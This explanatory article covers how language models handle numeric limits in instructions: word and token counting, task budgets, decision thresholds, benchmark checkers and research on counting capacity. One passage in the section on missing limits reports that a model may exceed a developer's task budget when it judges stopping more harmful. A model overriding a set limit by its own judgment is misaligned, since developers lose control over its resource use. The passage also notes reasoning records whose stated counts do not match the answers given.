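# How language models interpret and apply numeric limits in their instructions

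## What a numeric limit asks of a language model

A language model is a program that takes text as input and writes text in reply. People direct it with written instructions, many of which contain numeric limits, such as "at most 100 words", "exactly five items", "no more than ten tool calls" or "no refunds above $50". A numeric limit is a number that separates compliance from violation. A reply of 101 words breaks the first limit, however good it is otherwise.

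OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes a block of length instructions for developers to copy and adjust. The default for a typical answer is "3–6 sentences or ≤5 bullets". A yes-or-no question with a short explanation gets at most two sentences, and a complex task gets one short overview paragraph followed by at most five bullets. GPT-5.2 has to classify a question as typical, simple or complex before it can apply any of these limits, and the block gives no numeric test for doing so.

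The block contains both rules and standards. A rule is an instruction whose author fixed its content in advance, so applying it takes little judgment. "At most five bullets" is a bright-line rule, meaning one with a sharp boundary. A standard, such as the block's instruction to avoid long narrative paragraphs, leaves its content to judgment at the time of use.

OpenAI's later advice leans further towards standards. *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide from 2026, recommends setting a general level of detail and then describing what a short answer must include. The style prompts in *Using GPT-6* ask for clear, concise paragraphs without giving a number. However, one sample prompt in the GPT-5.6 guide still uses a number, asking for the five most important risks in a database migration plan.

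### Who sets the limit

A limit usually reaches the model in one of two places. The system prompt holds the instructions that the maker of an application puts ahead of the conversation, often out of the user's sight. The user prompt is whatever the person using the application types. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the application maker's instructions "developer" messages. In common usage "system prompt" covers both.)

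When two limits conflict, it matters where each one appears. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and the later of two conflicting instructions of equal rank applies. Suppose a shop's system prompt allows at most five bullets and a customer asks for ten. The limit of five applies, and a customer who cannot see the system prompt may well think the model has miscounted. If the customer asks for 100 words and two messages later for 200, 200 applies. Anyone judging compliance needs to see the whole conversation, including the system prompt.

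### Tokens, words and the end of a reply

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives rough conversions for English of four characters per token and 75 words per 100 tokens. At that rate, a 100-word reply is about 133 tokens. The rate varies with the language, the model and the text. For example, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

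A word limit is stated in words, but the model works in tokens. Software converts each token into a number from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it, and that number doesn't show how many letters the token has or whether it completes a word. The model has to learn this in training. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) lists this among the reasons models struggle with a request for 100 words.

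A limit in tokens would not necessarily suit a model better. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, had several models from 2024, including GPT-4o, number the units in texts, such as words or tokens, one by one. The models made larger errors with tokens than with words. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models judge length mainly by meaning and much less by the mechanics of their own output.

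A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The reply ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token. This procedure includes no word counter, so a limit of at most 100 words can work only through the probabilities. The end-of-sequence token has to become likely before the 101st word, and the text has to reach a point by then where it makes sense to stop.

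The number in the prompt does have some effect on the length of the response. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark for length instructions, includes prompts that differ only in the number, such as a summary of 256 words against one of 8,192, and the models generally distinguished well between the limits. Models also hold information about length long before the response ends. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* that a model's internal state on reading the prompt already encodes the length of the response to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used such states to estimate how many tokens remained while a response was under way. None of this guarantees that a model can hit a number exactly, because an estimate good enough to separate a paragraph from an essay may be too rough to separate 100 words from 103.

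Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI counts and bills these hidden reasoning tokens as output, so a two-line answer can use many output tokens. A word limit on the answer does not apply to the reasoning, so a model can in principle draft a reply there and count its words before answering.

### Output limits, budgets and decision thresholds

An output limit applies to the number of words, characters, sentences or items a model writes. To meet it, the model has to keep a running count and plan an ending. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, tested both with prompts such as a request for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model has to keep track of when it reaches the ninth word, and it has to word the sentence so that "telescope" can come next. They tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,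 an open model from 2024. For targets below 11 words, its sentences were almost always exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still under four words at a target of 24.

"At most" is easier to satisfy than "exactly" because a model can stop early. Numbered items are easier to track than words because once the model has written "4." in front of an item, it can read the running count in the text.

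A budget limits the tokens, tool calls, money or time a model uses while working. (A tool call is a request that the model sends to another program, such as a search engine.) The model has to track what it has used, including material it did not write, such as tool results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lets developers set a token budget for a whole task. In an example in its *Task budgets*, Claude has 100,000 tokens for a security audit of some code. It uses 5,000 on thinking and a first tool call, which leaves 95,000. The tool's result adds 2,800 tokens and Claude's next step another 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 bring the balance to 81,000. The developer's program sends about 20,800 tokens of input over the task, because every request repeats the conversation so far. The budget counts each item only once, for a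 total of 19,000 tokens.

Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation, so Claude does not have to add up what it has used. Without a countdown, a model must work out its usage from the record of its own actions. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents, which are models that look for information over many steps, often left a large allowance of tool calls unused. Their accuracy rose when a small add-on showed them how many calls they had used and how many remained after each step.

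Depending on how a budget is worded, a model may have to do arithmetic as well as keep track of what it has used. One prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives the price of a tool call, a total budget of $10,000 for 500 questions, and the numbers of questions answered and calls made so far, but not how many calls the model can still afford. If each call costs $400 and the model has made ten, it would have to subtract $4,000 from $10,000 and divide the remaining $6,000 by $400 to find that it can make 15 more. Another version of the prompt includes this number.

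A decision threshold is a number that the model must compare with a fact, or with its own confidence, to decide what to do. To follow "Refuse refunds above $50", the model has to find the amount in the conversation, compare it with 50 and act on the result, but it doesn't have to count anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guide sets a threshold of about 10,000 tokens of input, above which the model should first outline the sections relevant to the request. This is harder to apply because the model may not have an exact figure for the length of its input and so has to estimate it. An instruction to answer only when at least 90% sure is harder still, because there is no confidence figure to compare until the model produces one.

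The kinds of limit also differ in how much a near miss matters. A reply of 103 words against a limit of 100 is slightly too long, but refusing an allowable $49 refund is the wrong decision, however close the amount is to the limit.

Software can also enforce a cap, but this works differently from an instruction. On a help page about response length, OpenAI pairs a request for a summary of about 80 words with a maximum of 120 output tokens. Eighty words come to about 107 tokens, so the summary should fit. If the model overruns, generation stops at token 120, even mid-sentence, so the output is within the cap but the summary is unfinished. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning also counts toward the cap and may use up all 120 tokens before any answer appears. Anthropic likewise distinguishes its task budget, which is advisory, from the separate maximum that cuts a response off.

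### Four reasons for missing a limit

Suppose that the limit is 100 words and the reply has 130. Four different faults can produce that result.

A model may misread what a numeric limit applies to. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a case from a collection of real chats in which a user asked for the area of a circle, rounded to 15 digits of pi. The model rounded the area to about 15 digits instead of rounding pi first and then calculating the area. Counting digits perfectly would not have prevented this error, because the model applied the limit to the wrong number.

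The model may have the right number and the right unit but lose count, so that its running total drifts from the true one. Every model has a counting capacity, a sequence length beyond which its exact counts usually fail, and errors in recognising the units add to the miscount. Yuan and colleagues broke down the length errors of their 2024 models and found that counting contributed most, followed by failure to identify the units.

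Bad planning is a third possibility. The model counts accurately but reaches word 95 with two points still to make. Yuan and colleagues found planning to be the smallest source of error, though their measure was lenient. They asked models to allot words to each part of an answer and checked whether the allotments added up to the target. A plan can pass that check and still give 20 words to a point that needs 50. However, they also had another model rate the quality of the plans, and it gave them around four out of five.

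Finally, the model may set the limit aside for another goal. Anthropic warns that Claude may occasionally exceed a task budget if stopping partway through an action would do more harm than completing it. That can be sensible, since leaving a set of files half-changed may be worse than using a few thousand extra tokens, but it still violates the limit. Some of what Yuan and colleagues call aligning error, where the length misses the target even by the model's own count, probably belongs here too. They attribute this error to the difficulty of keeping the content complete while meeting the limit.

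A few checks help to separate the four. Asking the model to restate the limit will often expose a misreading. Asking it to count the words in its finished reply tests its counting. If it reports 98 words for a text of 130, it has a counting problem, but if it reports 130, it more likely went over for some other reason. This check is imperfect because counting a finished text is a different task from keeping count while writing. Repeating the request on a subject with very little to say shows whether the pressure to go over came from the content.

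### Training with a reward that a program can check

Developers can also train a model to keep limits through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score, or reward, for each output and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In verifiable-reward training, a program checks the output and assigns the reward. Word limits suit this method because a few lines of code can count words, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a response follows "be brief". Zhang and colleagues trained four small open models this way on 8,732 requests with lengths between 10 and 4,000 words. A program turned each response's tokens back into text and counted the words, and the reward rose as the count approached the requested length. They also trained each model to count the words in its own finished responses, because they attribute models' failures to meet length limits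 to a poor internal sense of length. The reward depends entirely on the program's count, so a model trained this way learns to meet limits under that program's definition of a word.

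## Stating exactly what the number means

Two people can check the same reply against "Keep it under 100 words" and disagree about whether it complies. One may count "well-known" as two words, include the title, or accept a reply of exactly 100 words. An author who wants a testable limit has six choices to make. The last column of this table gives one possible set of choices.

| Choice | What the author decides | One answer for "under 100 words" |
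|---|---|---|
| Unit | Words, characters, sentences, items or tokens | Words |
| Counter | The program or procedure that does the counting | Anything between two spaces is one word |
| Boundary | Whether a reply of exactly the stated length passes | 100 words passes |
| Text covered | Whether headings, code, quotations and reasoning count | Everything the user sees, except code |
| Tolerance | How large a miss the check forgives | None |
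| Exceptions | When the limit does not apply | The user asks for a longer reply |

With these answers, the instruction becomes "Use at most 100 words, not counting code, unless the user asks for a longer reply." The instruction can leave the definition of a word to the checking program, but then the model has to guess it.

### One passage under three counters

Even in grammar, "word" has no single meaning. "I'm" is one word on the page, but it contains a pronoun and a verb. Programs also differ in what they count as a word.

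Word processors generally count whatever stands between spaces as a word. SitePoint's programming article *Counting Real Words with Ruby* describes typing "Ruby", three single digits, a lone quotation mark and an email address on one line in Microsoft Word. Word counted six words, so it counted the quotation mark as one.

*MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that attaches limits and other instructions to mathematics problems, counts words differently. Its code treats every unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores as one word. An apostrophe, hyphen or decimal point ends a run, so "don't" counts as two words.

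The SitePoint author would not count numbers as words. A third counter, based on that view, splits text at spaces and counts only the pieces with at least one letter.

For example, a short passage might consist of the heading `## Returns policy` and one sentence, "We don't accept same-day returns after 4:30." The hash signs mark a heading in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting.

| Counter | Heading | Sentence | Total | At most 10 | Exactly 10 | At least 10 |
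|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces between spaces | 3 | 7 | 10 | met | met | met |
| Runs of letters, digits or underscores | 2 | 10 | 12 | broken | broken | met |
| Pieces with at least one letter | 2 | 6 | 8 | met | broken | broken |

Splitting on spaces counts the hash signs as a word and keeps "don't", "same-day" and "4:30" whole. MathIF's counter ignores the hash signs but splits each of those three in two. The letter counter ignores both the hash signs and the time. Whether the passage meets a limit of at most ten words therefore depends on the counter. If the heading doesn't count, the totals fall to 7, 10 and 6 respectively, all within the limit.

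The disagreement is smaller in ordinary prose, but it can still determine whether a reply near the limit passes. If a reply has 100 words when split at spaces, including five contractions and five two-part compounds such as "same-day", MathIF's counter gives 110.

Code also makes words harder to count. GNU's *What to Count?*, part of a programming tutorial, treats the function name `multiply-by-seven` as a single symbol, while MathIF's counter would count it as three words. In Symfony, a toolkit for building websites, the same text could in principle get different counts for different users, because the word-count check follows the current user's language and region by default.

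If another program, such as a web form with a word limit, will accept or reject the text, the author should test with that program's counter. If the limit is only there to keep the text short for the reader, the choice of counter matters less, as long as everyone comparing results uses the same one.

A limit on list items also needs a rule for counting them. MathIF's code counts a line as a bullet if it starts with a hyphen or a single asterisk, even if it is indented. It therefore counts indented sub-points and a dividing line of three hyphens as bullets, but not numbered points.

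Specifying in the prompt how the limit will be counted avoids some of these surprises. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Its request for an exact number of bullets includes a sample bullet. One of its paragraph instructions defines paragraphs as separated by a line of three asterisks, and another by two line breaks. These definitions can give different totals for the same reply, but the prompt specifies which one applies.

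### Exactly, at most, at least and about

The words around the number decide which lengths pass. LIFEBench, for instance, tests "equal to", "at most" and "at least" separately.

| Wording | Lengths that pass |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 words | 0 to 99 |
| At most 100 words | 0 to 100 |
| Exactly 100 words | 100 |
| At least 100 words | 100 or more |
| 90 to 110 words | 90 to 110, if both ends count |
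| About 100 words | Undefined until the author sets a tolerance |

"Under 50 words" allows one word fewer than "at most 50 words", and people mix the two up. *Check the number of words* gives a sample rule for descriptions in XML, a format for structured documents. The rule's error message gives the limit as less than 50 words, but the rule reports an error only above 50, so a description of exactly 50 words breaks the written limit and passes the check. In Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), a set of tests for the IFEval checker, a text of 16 words has to fail "less than 16" and pass "at least 16". MathIF's code is adapted from Google's and has only these two comparisons for word limits, so a tester who wants "at most 100" has to enter "less than 101".

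A bare number can also leave it unclear whether the limit is a minimum or an exact count. When a MathIF prompt includes the instruction that the response "must have 3 sections", the code accepts three or more, but a reader could just as easily take the instruction to mean exactly three. For bullets, both the prompt and the code require an exact number.

"Exactly" leaves no room for a counting error by the model or a difference in how two counters count. It makes sense when the number itself matters, such as when a form has five boxes and needs five answers. "At most", taken literally, allows even an empty reply, though MathIF's code fails every empty response. A model can always meet an "at least" limit by padding.

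"About 100 words" needs a tolerance before anyone can test it. The usual measure is length deviation, which is the actual length minus the target, divided by the target. A reply of 108 words has a deviation of 8/100, or 8%. With a tolerance of 10% either way, "about 100" means 90 to 110. A tolerance on a maximum applies only above it, so "at most 100, with 5% tolerance" means a limit of 105. The prompt's author can put the tolerance only in the checker, so that the model still uses 100 as its target or limit.

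Soft wording can also make a range ambiguous. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a benchmark based on business writing. Its prompts tell the model to comply with all the requirements that follow, but one of them is to keep paragraphs short, "ideally 2-4 sentences". It isn't clear whether a five-sentence paragraph violates that. Another MOSAIC requirement, that sentences should not exceed 25 words, sets a clear limit.

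### What text the limit covers

A limit on "the response" may or may not include a greeting, a heading, a table, a quotation or a closing offer of help. If a user asks for a 100-word answer that quotes a 60-word contract clause, the model has 40 words for its own explanation if the quotation counts and 100 if it doesn't.

Formatting can add words that nobody reads. Some MOSAIC prompts ask for markers at the beginning and end of the text, or for the reply to be placed in a data structure with a field named "response". A counter run on the raw output may include the markers and the field name. The count should cover only the text the reader will see, unless the limit exists for the software receiving the output.

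A word limit normally covers only the visible answer, and MathIF's evaluation code removes any reasoning before it checks the reply. A developer who also wants to limit the reasoning needs a budget for it.

The author also has to say whether the limit applies to the whole reply or to each part. "Give three options in at most 50 words" could allow a total of 50 words or 150. MOSAIC's 25-word limit applies to each sentence, so a single sentence over 25 words breaks it, even in a short reply.

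### Exceptions

Adding "unless the task requires more" turns much of the rule back into a standard. A tester can't call a 140-word reply a violation without judging how many words the task required. Two testers may judge this differently, and the model may have applied a third interpretation.

An exception is easier to check if it depends on something in the conversation. For example, "unless the user asks for a longer reply" can usually be checked by reading only the user's messages. This exception also lets the user's request override the developer's limit, which would otherwise take priority under OpenAI's ranking of instructions. A developer can also set a second limit for a named case, such as at most 100 words normally and at most 300 when the user asks for a comparison of products. Someone still has to judge whether the user asked for a comparison, but the longer reply now has a limit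 too.

If the author can't list in advance the cases where the model may exceed the limit, they could tell it to state its reason whenever it does. The exception would still be imprecise, but a tester could detect overuse by counting how often the model uses it and reading the reasons.

### How small prompt edits changed reply length

In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a prompt that bring a reply within a word limit. They started with 100 how-to questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed edits that each added, removed or replaced one idea in the prompt, such as adding "Set word count as 50 words". The model under test answered the edited prompt, and a program counted the words. Any reply of fewer than 50 words was a success. The researchers told Gemini that the aim was to make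 the model keep to a word count, but they didn't tell it the threshold.

For each of seven models, Gemini then turned the results of roughly 2,500 edits into a list of ten strategies, divided into good and bad. Kalibhat and colleagues tested the lists on 100 new questions, with up to four edits per question. Without a list, between 25% and 34% of the edit sequences succeeded, depending on the model. With a list, the success rate rose to 49% for GPT-4o, 86% for GPT-5 and 93% for GPT-5-mini.

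All seven lists recommend stating a number of words and warn against using vague terms such as "brief" on their own. GPT-5's list also recommends asking for a single paragraph, and the lists for the two Gemini models recommend asking for one sentence. Four lists warn against attaching the limit to the wrong text, as in "Set word count of prompt as fifty words", which limits the question and leaves the answer as long as before.

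The list for GPT-5-mini also includes a warning that requests for 100, 200 or 250 words often fail. This is largely because the scoring counts any reply of more than 49 words as a failure, even a reply of exactly 100 words to a request for 100. GPT-5-mini would have had a success rate of zero on these longer targets even if it had hit every one. The same applies to the list's warning about a range of 50 to 75 words, and to GPT-5's apparent trouble with a minimum of 40, since a reply of 60 words meets that minimum but counts as a failure. None of these results shows that a model missed the number in its prompt.

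One of the warnings in GPT-5's list, that a maximum of 100 characters is unreliable, probably does reflect a real miss. A reply that failed the test had at least 50 words, and 50 ordinary words don't fit into 100 characters. The list also calls a limit of four sentences unreliable, but a reply can easily stay within four sentences and still contain more than 50 words.

The lists are more useful for finding wordings to try than for ranking them. Gemini wrote them as summaries, without a success rate for each wording. They are also inconsistent, since character limits are recommended in the list for GPT-5-mini but advised against in the one for GPT-5. The lists for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano are almost identically worded, so they hardly count as two separate findings.

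### When a maximum acts as a target

"At most 100 words" allows a reply of 20 words, but a model may aim for nearly 100 because the number is often the only information about length in the prompt. People can read maximums the same way. An applicant who sees a 500-word limit on a form may reasonably assume that 50 words would look thin. Training could strengthen this tendency. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the reward rose as a reply approached the requested length. That suits a request for exactly 100 words, but the same reward applied to a maximum would teach a model to write close to the limit.

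There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. To tell whether replies bunch just below a maximum, we would need the distribution of their lengths. Kalibhat and colleagues report only whether replies had fewer than 50 words. Their closest evidence is for GPT-5, where they list a stated maximum of 100 words as often failing, meaning that the replies had 50 words or more. Some of those replies may have been just under 100 words and others well over. IFEval's results and MathIF's leaderboard give the share of instructions that models followed, which doesn't show bunching either.

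A large maximum doesn't always make a reply longer. One example in IFEval asks who built the first artificial ice rink, including the name, location and year, in less than 487 words. The reply uses 11. This is a single example, but it suggests a narrow question can keep an answer short whatever the maximum.

Bunching just under the limit would also be hard to interpret on its own. If a model gives a 95-word reply under a 100-word limit, it could be padding a 30-word answer, or it could be shortening a longer one only as much as it has to. A full explanation of how to cook an omelette, for example, might naturally take 300 words. A better test is to ask questions that naturally have short answers, each with no limit, with a maximum of 100 words and with a maximum of 200. If the replies grow with the maximum, the model is treating it as a target.

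Until someone has run that test on the model, it is safer to give the usual length as well as the maximum: "Usually 30 to 50 words, and never more than 100." The model then has a target the author actually wants.

### Strict and loose checking

Once the limit is fixed, the tester has to decide how forgiving the check should be. IFEval reports two results. Strict checking applies the test to the reply as the model wrote it. Loose checking applies the same test to eight versions of the reply and passes it if any of them passes. The versions come from three changes:

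- removing common formatting marks, such as the asterisks around bold text
- removing the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, which may be a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The eight versions are the original, each change alone, each pair of changes, and all three together. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction in IFBench, a later benchmark with 58 new kinds of instruction. Its loose check also removes first and last lines and certain formatting marks.

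Suppose the limit is at most 100 words. A reply with "Sure, here it is:" on its first line, followed by 98 words, has 102 words and fails the strict check. It passes the loose check because removing the first line leaves 98 words, and many users would accept that result. But a 150-word reply made of two 75-word paragraphs, each stored as one line, also passes the loose check, because removing either paragraph leaves 75 words. Zhou and colleagues warn about this kind of error and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

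Loose checking can delete lines but not add words, so it can pass a reply that exceeds a maximum word count but never one that falls short of a minimum. It can also pass a reply with too many items. If the prompt asks for exactly five bullets and the reply ends with a sixth, removing the last line leaves five.

Averaged over all of IFEval's instruction types, loose checking raised scores modestly in 2023. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions under strict checking and 85.4% under loose checking. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, followed 55.8% and 59.1%. These averages include instructions about keywords and capital letters, so they don't show how much loose checking inflates results for word limits alone. For a maximum length, the strict score is safer. An author who doesn't mind a short introduction can state that the limit excludes it.

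In *MathIF*'s code, "loose" instead refers to the share of a prompt's instructions that the reply followed. If a prompt sets a word limit and requires a keyword, a reply that meets only the word limit scores one half, but each instruction is still marked pass or fail. MOSAIC, by Purpura and colleagues, allows partial credit within a single requirement. Its programs for checking format, vocabulary and sentence structure return a score between 0 and 1. If such a score were the share of sentences within the 25-word limit, a reply with one overlong sentence out of ten would get 0.9, while a pass-or-fail check would give it zero.

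## Finding out whether the model can count the unit

A tester can measure counting separately from planning and writing by giving the model a finished text and asking how long it is. *TASE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, has one task of this kind and another in which the model writes a text of a given length. Accuracy on both fell sharply as the length grew. In the writing task, average accuracy was over 60% when the requested length was under 10 words and less than 10% when it was over 75 words.

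### Identical items at increasing lengths

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, usually the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many times "a" occurred. The system prompt told the model to return a single integer. The first row had one item, and each later row had one more, up to 3,000. Only the exact number was correct, and the models couldn't run code or use other tools. Many models can answer with reasoning on or off, and counting these settings separately gives 296 measurements.

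A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it usually fails to count exactly. The length at which it first makes an error is a poor estimate of this capacity, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model still gave an exact answer at some greater length.

Dai and Fan therefore fit two accuracy rates to the whole record, p₁ up to some length and p₂ beyond it, where p₁ must be above one half and p₂ below. They try every possible cut and keep the one that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose there are n lengths, the cut comes after the first k, and the model has c₁ right answers before the cut and c₂ after it. Then p₁ is c₁/k, p₂ is c₂/(n − k), and the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

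c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

For example, suppose a model counts rows of 1 to 20 items, and every answer is right up to 10 except at 7, and wrong from 11 except at 13. A cut after 10 gives accuracy rates of 90% and 10% and a log-likelihood of −6.5. No other cut gives a higher value, and a cut just before the first error gives −8.4. The method accepts a boundary only if using two rates instead of one raises the log-likelihood by more than ln n, which is 3.0 here. A single rate of 50% gives −13.9, a difference of 7.4, so the method accepts the boundary and the capacity is 10.

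### Where the models lost count

When wrong answers determined a model's capacity, it was far below 3,000 items. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. In some other scans, the model reached its limit of 8,192 output tokens before wrong answers could determine its capacity, so Dai and Fan report only a lower bound for those scans.

| Model | Counting capacity |
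|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 with reasoning off, 627 with it on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 with reasoning off, 174 with it on |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 with reasoning off, 96 with it on |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 with reasoning off, 89 with it on |
| GPT-4o | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 |

Newer models have improved only a little. The median was 35 for the four models from 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same years, the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. A new version can also be worse than the one it replaces. Claude Opus 4.6 lost count at about 620 items and Opus 4.7 at under 160. The newest OpenAI models in the catalogue belong to the GPT-5.6 family, so GPT-6 users would have to run the test themselves. The test is inexpensive, as evaluating all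 the proprietary models cost about $200.

Counting accuracy drops abruptly as lists get longer. Claude Fable 5 gave the exact count at almost every length up to 317. In repeat scans, its accuracy was at least 80% at 313 items and 20% or less by 345. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same drop came between 86 and 104 items. A test that stopped at 80 items would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

Repeat scans that started near the boundary mostly put it in about the same place. Scans that started from short rows varied more, and one repeat for Claude Sonnet 5 gave 64 instead of 89. Dai and Fan therefore don't treat differences of 20% to 30% between two models as meaningful. The lengths at which a model fails and the wrong answers it gives are still distinctive enough to identify it. They scanned a reseller that offered access to Claude, GPT and Grok models. All the Claude names they scanned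 had a capacity of 460 to 480 and nearly identical answers, while the GPT and Grok names had a capacity of 44 to 46. The operator later confirmed that all the Claude names led to one Claude model and the rest led to a small OpenAI model.

### The errors and the effect of format

Some wrong answers miss by a fixed amount, often close to 50 or 100, and others land on the same round number whatever the true count. In 32 of 47 errors beyond its boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words, for example "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so it must have lost the hundred before writing the final answer, possibly while reasoning. The last digit was usually still right, so an answer that looks carefully counted, like 197, can still be off by 100.

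The capacity also depends on what the items look like. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas, but only 42 separated by spaces and 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tried 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and differences between formats for 6%. The remaining 18% came from noise and from formats affecting some models more than others. The models ranked in mostly the same order of capacity from one format to the next.

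These shares depend on the models differing widely in ability. Among six open models of more similar ability, the model accounted for 39% and the format for 30%. The number of tokens per item explained very little in the larger group. A capacity of 89 therefore describes Claude Sonnet 5 counting comma-separated letters, and a tester who cares about bullets or words needs to test with those instead.

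### Why reasoning didn't raise the median

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. However, seven models gained more than half their capacity and two lost more than a third. Sixteen models had hit the token cap with reasoning on, so Dai and Fan reran those with four times the allowance. The median change rose only from zero to one item, though ten of the sixteen still didn't reach a clear counting limit.

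Reasoning gives a model space to write down a running total, but the total is only useful if the model can find its place again. In "pears, apples, plums", a model can write "apples, 2" and continue with plums, but in a long row of identical letters, writing "a, 40" doesn't show which "a" comes next.

Other tasks support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 had a capacity of 89, but it could follow a shuffled chain of about 300 links, each naming the next word. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most Dai and Fan tried. Each link or sum has its own text, so the model can tell which ones it has already handled.

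The researchers also read 697 reasoning records that ended in a wrong answer, using a language model to help classify them. In 434, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Often the model had counted its own written copy of the row, which stopped in the wrong place. One model listed items up to 1,000 before noting that it hadn't counted the row in the prompt. Correct answers could also fail to follow from the reasoning. Another model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so these records may leave out work the model did. Even so, a tester shouldn't take a confident account of counting as proof that the model counted.

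### Why a capacity of 89 is not an 89-word limit

When a model can write out its steps, ordinary words should be easier to count than identical letters, because the differences between words help the model keep its place. Numbered list entries are easier still, because the numbers already give the count. Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore, in principle, count far more than 89 words.

When a model has to count silently and answer at once, it can be less accurate with mixed items than with identical ones. Dai and Fan mixed a target symbol with other symbols and asked six open models how often the target appeared. Their accuracy was between 10% and 48%, at counts that the same models handled easily in rows of identical items. This task is harder than counting every word in a text, because the model also has to ignore the other symbols, but it shows that variety alone doesn't make silent counting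 easier.

A model following a word limit has to count while it writes. Dai and Fan tested the effect of a second task by having two models solve another problem in the same prompt as the count. Following a chain of links cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to about two thirds of its usual level in all five scans. Most of the other tasks had little effect beyond that of the extra text they added to the prompt. A task with a grid of digits may have lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's count, but the difference from the control was too small to be sure. Dai and Fan didn't test writing prose as the second task.

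Finally, a near miss is scored as a failure in this test. A model that outputs 98 for a row of 100 fails, though an error of two words may not matter to someone who wants a reply of about 100.

### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called its internal state. The researchers fitted a linear formula that estimates the count from this state. Below the capacity, the rounded estimate from the early layers matched the true count between 69% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, it matched much less often.

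Just past the capacity, the estimate from the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count, though more slowly, and in one model hardly at all. The estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose. So the model retains some information about the size of the row that doesn't reach the answer.

Being able to read a count from the internal state doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers tested this by replacing the states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a row of a different length. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b then continued from the other row's total. The same change worked in 9 of 20 cases in a second model and 7 of 18 in a third. This suggests that the models keep a running total through the row, at least when they answer immediately.

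Dai and Fan suspect that the same ability matters in long tasks where every step changes the overall state. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the METR time horizon, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete, even after they controlled for general capability. They found this correlation by searching 66 benchmarks, and it holds up after a statistical correction for the size of that search. But it is unclear whether knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of its time horizon, and they say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long-running work.

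### Lists of different words

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to "exactly five items" in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven open models, mostly from 2024, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items as a single integer. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained rare words, foreign words or random strings of letters and digits.

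Accuracy on lists of common words ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven, where it tended to say 12. Testing it only on lists with an even number of items would have greatly overstated its accuracy. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its count was almost always too low. OLMo's wrong answers were mostly the same few mid-range numbers.

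Results for Llama 3.1 70B also show that a counting capacity measured on letters doesn't carry over to word lists. In Dai and Fan's test, the model could count 16 identical letters. When Ait Hou and colleagues tested a compressed version on lists of common words, it was right on only 43% of them, though no list had more than 15 items.

All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens, so long or unusual items weren't the problem. The strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped. When a model answered wrong, the true count was usually still present inside it, as in Dai and Fan's work. A linear formula could recover the count in 85% to 96% of those cases.

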